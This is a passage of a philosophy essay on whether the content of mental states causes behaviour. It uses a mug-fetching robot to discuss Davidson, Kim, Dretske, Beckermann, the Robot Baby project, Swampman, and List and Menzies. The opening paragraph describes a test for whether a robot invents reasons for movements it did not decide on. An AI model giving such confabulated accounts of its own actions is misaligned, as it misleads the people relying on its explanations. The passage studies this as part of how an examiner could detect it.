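She can also adapt the switched-photographs test for the robot. An assistant takes over the controls and steers the robot into the bathroom, and she asks why it went there. A robot whose explanations come from its own decisions should say that it didn't decide to go, or that it doesn't know. If it says that it wanted to check for mugs by the sink, it is making up a reason to fit its movements. This test is fair only if the robot keeps some record of its decisions during the takeover, since otherwise it has nothing to compare with its movements.

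A robot could pass most of these tests even if separate systems controlled its movements and its speech, because both systems might use the same cameras. When the robot sees someone move the mugs to the study, one system steers it to the study and the other says that the mugs are there. The explanation changes with the action, though neither system has any information about the other. To detect this, the examiner has to change something that, in such a robot, only the movement system uses. If she can edit the robot's memory, she adds a false record of mugs in the bedroom to the map it navigates by, changing nothing else. If the robot goes to the bedroom and says that it expected to find mugs there, its explanation comes from the record that sent it. If it goes there but says that it did so because the mugs are in the study, its explanation has a different source.

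## Whether what a state means can cause anything

When the robot turns into the kitchen, a pattern of electric charge in its memory has produced, through a series of circuits, the voltage that drives its motors. The pattern records that there is a mug in the kitchen, so according to the sixth premise, Content, it is about the apartment. But the robot would have turned in the same way if that pattern had recorded the position of a vase, or nothing at all. So it is hard to see how what the pattern is about could affect what the robot does.

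Dretske compared this with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but the glass would still have broken if the word had meant something else.

Editing the robot's memory can show that the memory affects its route, but not whether what the memory means affects it. The edit changes both the physical pattern and what the pattern records, so a sceptic can say that only the pattern mattered. On that view, the robot's states are about the apartment and cause its behaviour, but what they mean has no effect on that behaviour.

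### Reasons as causes

In the 1950s many philosophers denied that reasons are causes. They thought that giving a reason makes an action intelligible without identifying what produced it. Donald Davidson argued against them in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a woman wants coffee and also wants to get away from a dull guest. Either desire gives her a reason to go to the kitchen, but she may be going only for the coffee. Davidson held that the coffee is her reason because wanting it caused her to go. He thought his opponents had no good way to explain the difference between having a reason and acting for it.

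For Davidson, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that a particular action is of that kind. His opponents had objected that a desire to go to the kitchen can't cause someone to go there, because a cause must be independent of its effect and the description of the desire already mentions going there. Davidson replied that this confuses events with descriptions of them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its wording, but something still caused the fire.

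Davidson later added that every mental event is also a physical event. If so, the robot's belief that the mug is in the kitchen is the same event as its memory being in a certain electrical state, and that event causes the trip. But the soprano's singing a word is also a physical event, and it breaks the glass whatever the word means. An event can be a cause even if some of its features make no difference to the effect, and a state's meaning might be one of those features.

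### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into an argument. Applied to the record in the robot's memory, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Distinctness: what the record means is not the same thing as any of its physical properties.
2. Closure: if a physical event, such as the turning of a wheel, has a cause, then it has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Exclusion: an event with a sufficient cause has no other, separate cause, unless it is overdetermined, as when two gunmen fire at once and either bullet would have killed the victim.
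4. No overdetermination: the meaning and the voltage are not like the two gunmen.
5. Therefore, what the record means does not cause the wheel to turn.

Distinctness is plausible because different robots could store the same fact in different physical forms. Closure is plausible too, because an engineer who traced the signal back from the wheel would never find a step that only a meaning could explain. It would also be strange if every trip to the kitchen had two independent causes that happened to agree. Critics most often reject the remaining premise, Exclusion.

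Kim directed the argument at philosophers who hold that mental states are causes but deny that they reduce to physical states. He himself keeps beliefs as causes by rejecting Distinctness. In his view, one can define a belief by its causal role and then identify it with whatever physical state plays that role. The robot's belief that there is a mug in the kitchen would be the state that seeing a mug there normally produces, and that sends the robot there when it wants a mug.

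But what a record is about also seems to depend on things outside the robot. Suppose apartments 4 and 5 are exactly alike, and two robots of the same model have explored one each. Their memories are physically identical, but one is about the kitchen in apartment 4 and the other about the kitchen in apartment 5. Given the same camera images and request, their wheels turn the same way. *It Is What You Think*, a paper on this problem, quotes a 1990 remark by Dretske that most materialists expect the facts that give a state its meaning to explain nothing about its effects, a view Dretske rejected.

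### Why the state is wired to the movement

Dretske answers by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause happens just before the effect and sets it off. A structuring cause is what made the trigger able to have that effect. In his example from *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes. He argued that how an animal represents the world can be a structuring cause of its behaviour, even though electrical and chemical events trigger that behaviour.

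Dretske's account of representation starts from indication, which needs no mind. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) says that a signal carries the information that something is true if its probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if it would not give that reading with an empty tank. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both happen to be at the same temperature, because its reading does not depend on the other room.

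One of his reasons for requiring a probability of 1 is that information should survive copying. If 0.9 were enough, a camera signal might make it 0.91 probable that there is a mug on the shelf, and a record in memory might make it 0.91 probable that the camera gave that signal. The record might then make the mug only 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, probable. That is below 0.9, so the record would not carry the information about the mug even though each step met the threshold.

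By this definition, information can't be false, so it can't by itself explain how a belief can be. Dretske therefore added that a representation has the function of indicating something. A broken fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is wrong because its function is to indicate the fuel level. People gave the gauge that function, but Dretske needed to explain how an internal state could get one without anyone assigning it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that it can get one through learning.

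Suppose that an apartment has its mugs in a red cupboard in the hall, and that a robot learns by trial and error to fetch them:

1. The robot has an internal state, R, that occurs when the red cupboard is in front of it. Because the mugs are in that cupboard, R also indicates that mugs are within reach.
2. At first R has no effect on the robot's arm. When someone asks for a mug, the robot opens doors at random.
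3. When it opens the door in front of it while R is present, it finds a mug, and its learning rule strengthens the link between R and opening the door. Doors that it opens without R lead to towels or coats, so the rule strengthens no other link.
4. After a dozen mugs, R makes the robot open the door whenever it is looking for a mug. Learning has recruited R to control the arm because of what R indicated, and so has given R the function of indicating mugs.
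5. Someone moves the mugs to the study. R still occurs in front of the cupboard, and the robot opens the door. R now misrepresents the cupboard's contents, because it still has the function it got from learning.

The request and the occurrence of R triggered the robot's latest attempt to open the cupboard. The structuring cause is that R indicated mugs while the robot was learning. If R had indicated coats instead, the learning rule would not have linked it to the arm. On this account, the voltage and the meaning do not compete, because the voltage explains why the arm moved, while what R indicated explains why R sends a voltage to the arm. Dretske also held that behaviour is the whole process in which an internal state produces a movement, not just the movement, so explaining why R is linked to the arm is a way of explaining the behaviour.

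In a second robot, a technician who knows where the mugs are programs R to open the cupboard. This robot behaves just like the one that learned, and its R indicates mugs just as reliably. But the link between R and the movement exists because of what the technician knew about the mugs, not because of what R indicated in the robot. Dretske made a similar point about a moth that dives when it hears a bat. Evolution built this reflex into the moth, so what the moth's own internal state indicates does not explain why that state controls its wings.

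The apartment robot is harder to classify than either of these. It may see a mug in the study once, without touching it, and go straight there when someone asks for a mug an hour later. No reward has yet linked this record to the robot's movements. A defender of Dretske could say that earlier training recruited a type of state. During training, records of where things were came to control the robot's movements because they indicated where things were, and each new record inherits that function. If so, part of the structuring cause is training that happened in other apartments, and this apartment supplies only the content of the record.

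It is also unclear what R has the function of indicating. During learning, R occurred with both the red cupboard and mugs, so its function could be to indicate either. The problem gets worse if R also occurs in front of a poster of the cupboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a general version, known as the disjunction problem. If both dogs and blows to the head can produce a state, why does it mean "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head"? If R means "cupboard or poster of a cupboard", the robot makes no mistake when it reaches for the poster.

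Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that theories like Dretske's, which look to an agent's past, cannot easily give a state one definite content and also allow it to be wrong. He proposes looking to the agent's future instead. If the robot in the apartment touches paper, treats the reach as a mistake and becomes better at telling posters from cupboards, that is a reason to say that R was about the cupboard.

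Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, object that the real structuring causes differ markedly from the facts about meaning that Dretske needs. In the robot's case, a dozen particular finds strengthened the link, and someone could list them all without mentioning what R indicates in general. Dretske's defender has to reply that the finds were not accidental but happened because R depended on where the cupboard was.

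### The police dog and the dinner bell

Dretske at first drew a sharp line between people and machines, in his lecture *Machines and the Mental* (1985), which Beckermann quotes at length in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989). His main example is a police dog trained to find marijuana. When marijuana is near, the dog is in an internal state that makes it wag its tail. The officer who sees this comes to believe that there is marijuana in the suitcase. Dretske denied that the dog believes this too. Its internal state has the right content, but "it isn't this content that wags the tail". When Dretske himself smells marijuana and wags his finger, he said, the finger moves because of what his internal state means. He thought machines were like the dog, in that they pick up and process information, but what their states mean does not explain what they do.

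Dretske used the example of a doorbell to show how a meaning could have effects in a person. Its ringing means that someone is at the door because the two regularly go together. A person who has been exposed to this regularity responds differently to the sound, so the regularity has changed how her nervous system works.

Beckermann pointed out that this is equally true of a dog. He imagined one called Hasso, who has learned to run to the kitchen when a bell rings because his owner always rings it when there is a full bowl there. If exposure to a regularity is how meaning gets its effects, Hasso's behaviour depends on meaning as much as Dretske's does. In the 1988 book, Dretske accepted that animals can act on what their internal states mean if learning has shaped their behaviour. The same reasoning could extend to machines. Dretske's objection fits the robot with the technician's link, but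 in a robot whose own experience linked R to its arm, what R indicated helps to explain what the robot does.

Beckermann also made the more basic criticism that the meaning of a sign has no effect on behaviour even in people. Suppose that someone shouts "Fire!" in response to signs that mean there is a fire. If their meaning alone made her shout, she would have to respond to every such sign, including a sentence in a language she had never learned. If meaning mattered only in signs she knew, a change in the meaning of a familiar sign should still change her behaviour. Beckermann used Hasso to show that it needn't. Suppose the owner decides that from today he will ring the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, but Hasso runs to the kitchen as before. Beckermann concluded that behaviour depends on the meaning that an animal or person associates with a sign, not on the meaning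 the sign has.

Dretske can reply by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. Hasso would not run to the kitchen now if the bell had not gone with food while he was learning, and the bell's new meaning comes too late to have shaped that behaviour. Likewise, moving the mugs does not stop the robot from opening the red cupboard the next time. But this reply gives up the idea that a sign's current meaning produces the movement.

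Beckermann's own account is that Hasso associates the bell with a full bowl if hearing it normally makes him believe that there is one. His evidence is that Hasso's response varies with the situation. If the living-room door is shut, he may jump out of the window and come back in through the garden door. If he is already in the kitchen, he may only turn round, and if he isn't hungry, he may go on dozing. Beckermann took a belief to be a state that affects behaviour in this way and that perception normally produces when, and only when, what is believed is true. He saw no obstacle in principle to building a machine with such states. The detours and new goals in the apartment would be good evidence that a robot has them.

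This explains how a bell can affect Hasso by appealing to a belief, but Kim's argument applies to that belief too. Beckermann acknowledged that internal states need a different analysis, because it would be circular to say that Hasso responds to one belief by forming another with the same content. He left that analysis for another occasion.

### Robot Baby

Cohen and Litch (1999), in *What are contentful mental states?*, considered Dretske's theory in light of their results with mobile robots. They found it attractive in many ways, but argued that it depends on a distinction between kinds of representation that nobody can maintain in practice when studying robots. They also argued that it fails to separate representations with different kinds of content.

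*Contentful Mental States for Robot Baby* (Cohen, Oates and colleagues, 2002) continued the project. The same four researchers had described the algorithms in *Robot Baby 2001*. They summarised Dretske's theory as three conditions: a state must indicate something, have the function of indicating it, and have acquired that function by learning. They adopted a simpler standard, on which a representation is meaningful if it reliably indicates something about the world and the agent uses this to guide its actions. They did not think learning could be kept as a requirement for having mental states, but they still wanted robots to learn meanings, because otherwise engineers have to supply them all.

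Their robot was a small wheeled machine with a camera, sonar and a gripper, which read its sensors ten times a second. It learned about its own activities as follows:

1. People cut the stream of readings into episodes, such as moving towards an object or crashing into one, without labelling them.
2. A program compared every pair of episodes. It stretched or compressed time, so that a slow drive past an object could match a fast one.
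3. The program grouped similar episodes and chose the most typical one in each group as a prototype.
4. Another program learned rules about how likely an action was to lead from one situation to another, and the robot used these rules to plan.

The groups agreed closely with those a person made from the same episodes, and the robot planned more often and more reliably as it gained experience. The prototypes therefore met the team's standard of indicating what was happening and guiding what the robot did. But Cohen and colleagues noticed that the prototype for driving past a cup described how the sensor readings change and contained nothing that stood for the cup. A robot with only such prototypes could not obey the instruction "Turn toward the cup". In the apartment, it might get past the furniture very well without any state about a mug.

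A program by Tim Oates, a member of the team, came closer to this. It found stretches of sound that recurred in people's speech and linked them to features of the objects in view. For example, people are more likely to say "square" when an object's height divided by its width is close to 1. The program treated the meaning of "square" as the probability, at each value of this ratio, that a speaker talking about the ratio will use the word. It had to estimate these probabilities because it could observe only which words a speaker used and what was in view, not what she was talking about. What it learned was enough to translate words between English, German and Mandarin Chinese, and to let a robot respond to spoken commands.

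Another of the team's programs looked for patterns in the order in which events begin and end. From 22,535 snapshots of nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot was touching something, it learned how the robot pushes an object: the robot stops on touching it, then moves forward and pushes while still in contact. The description is accurate, but the robot used it only for learning further patterns, so Cohen and colleagues did not count it as meaningful by their standard. In the case of the word "square", however, the robot's response to a command depended on what the program had learned, which offers a reply to a sceptic who says that meaning never causes anything.

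People still chose the form of the representations, supplied the method for picking objects out of the camera image and divided the episodes by hand. The team tried to automate the dividing with a program that splits sequences where the next item becomes hard to predict and where common patterns meet. It found 71% of the word boundaries in a passage from George Orwell's *1984* with the spaces removed. It did less well on the robot's activities, which averaged over 60 readings each, compared with about five letters for Orwell's words.

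The contrast between the robot that learned and the robot with the technician's link is therefore too simple for most real machines. A robot may have learned what "square" means using a camera system that someone else designed to measure shapes. Dretske's question is still useful, because one can ask it separately about each link between a state and a movement. But there may be no single answer to whether a robot's representations as a whole were learned or installed.

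### Swampman and the copied robot

In a 1987 thought experiment, Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica goes to Davidson's home and seems to greet his friends and write philosophy. Davidson said that this Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He also said that Swampman doesn't mean anything by the sounds he makes or have any thoughts.

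Dretske's theory also implies that Swampman's states have no content, since nothing in Swampman acquired its role through learning. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the opposite intuition, that Swampman's states must have content because he has eyes and hands and laughs when tickled, and that any theory that denies this must be mistaken. Dretske accepted the consequence and compared Swampman to a car that lightning had assembled by accident. If the needle on the car's dashboard doesn't move with the petrol level, the gauge isn't broken, because it never acquired the function of showing how much petrol is in the tank.

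Exact copies of a robot's memory are ordinary, so a strange verdict about them is harder to accept than one about Swampman, whom nobody will meet. Suppose a company trains one robot in the apartment with the red cupboard, then loads its memory into a new robot of the same model. The new robot opens the red cupboard on its first day. On a strict reading of Dretske, it has no belief about mugs because it has never found one there. The original robot has such a belief, even though no test of their behaviour or circuits could tell the two apart.

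This strict reading causes a problem in the apartment test, where the examiner may save the robot's memory and restore it before each run. Restoring a memory is a way of copying it, so the robot might lose its beliefs each time. A more generous reading avoids this. Unlike Swampman, the copy resembles the original because it was made from the original's memory. If R had not indicated mugs when the original was learning, the copy's R would not be linked to its arm either, so the copy's behaviour has the same structuring cause, one step further back. The technician's robot is still different, because no robot's R had to indicate anything before she installed the link.

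Some philosophers would reject both readings. In *Grounding Mental Content*, Young (2012) examines Dretske's theory and argues that intentionality cannot arise from causal structures. In her view, thoughts become connected to the world through interactions in which the subject is conscious. If she is right, then unless the original robot was conscious, its training would not give it beliefs, just as copying would not.

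To predict which door the copied robot will open, you need to know its present circuits, its surroundings and the request, but not where its memory came from. That history explains why the robot has these circuits. A sceptic can accept Dretske's explanation and still say that once the circuits are there, meaning has no further effect on what the robot does.

### The right level for a cause

Another reply to Kim rejects his Exclusion premise, which gives meaning a causal role in the present. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has been trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make it peck, so by Exclusion its being red should have caused nothing. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so it is more accurate to say that it pecked because the triangle was red. Yablo argued that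 a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include what the effect depended on and leave out needless detail. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two do not compete as the gunmen's bullets do. He thought a physical state is related to a mental state in a similar way.

Christian List and Peter Menzies gave a more exact version in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). A feature makes a difference to an effect if, in circumstances otherwise much like the actual ones, the effect occurs when the feature is present and does not occur when it is absent. Suppose the robot can store "mug in the kitchen" as pattern A, B or C, and "mug in the study" as pattern D or E. Today its memory contains A, and it goes to the kitchen. If A had been absent, B or C might have been there instead, and the robot would still have gone to the kitchen,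 so A's presence fails the test. The feature that A, B and C share, recording a mug in the kitchen, passes because the robot goes to the kitchen with any of them and to the study with D or E.

List and Menzies concluded that the exclusion principle is not true in general. In some cases, the higher-level cause even excludes the lower-level one, as the record's content excludes pattern A here. Whether this happens depends on how the system works. If the robot's circuits responded only to A, and B left it standing in the hall, the exact pattern would make the difference. An examiner who can edit the memory could test this by rewriting the same record in another pattern the robot uses.

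Kim would have rejected this, because he thought a cause must produce its effect, and that it isn't enough for the effect to depend on it. On that view, pattern A turned the wheels, regardless of what B would have done. So the disagreement is about causation in general, and someone who accepts the interventionist account used for the second premise, Cause, has reason to side with List and Menzies.

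Their reply still does not deal with the robots in apartments 4 and 5. Both memories contain pattern A, and both robots go to the kitchen. Calling this "recording a mug in the kitchen" leaves out which apartment's kitchen it is. That detail makes no difference to how the wheels turn, but it does make a difference to how the pattern got there. Suppose the examiner moves the mugs in apartment 4 to the study before either robot explores. When someone later asks for a mug, the robot from apartment 4 will head for the study, and the robot from apartment 5 will still head for the kitchen. The examiner could not find this connection between where the mugs were and where the robot goes by examining either robot's circuits as it sets off, because it depends on what each robot met while exploring.
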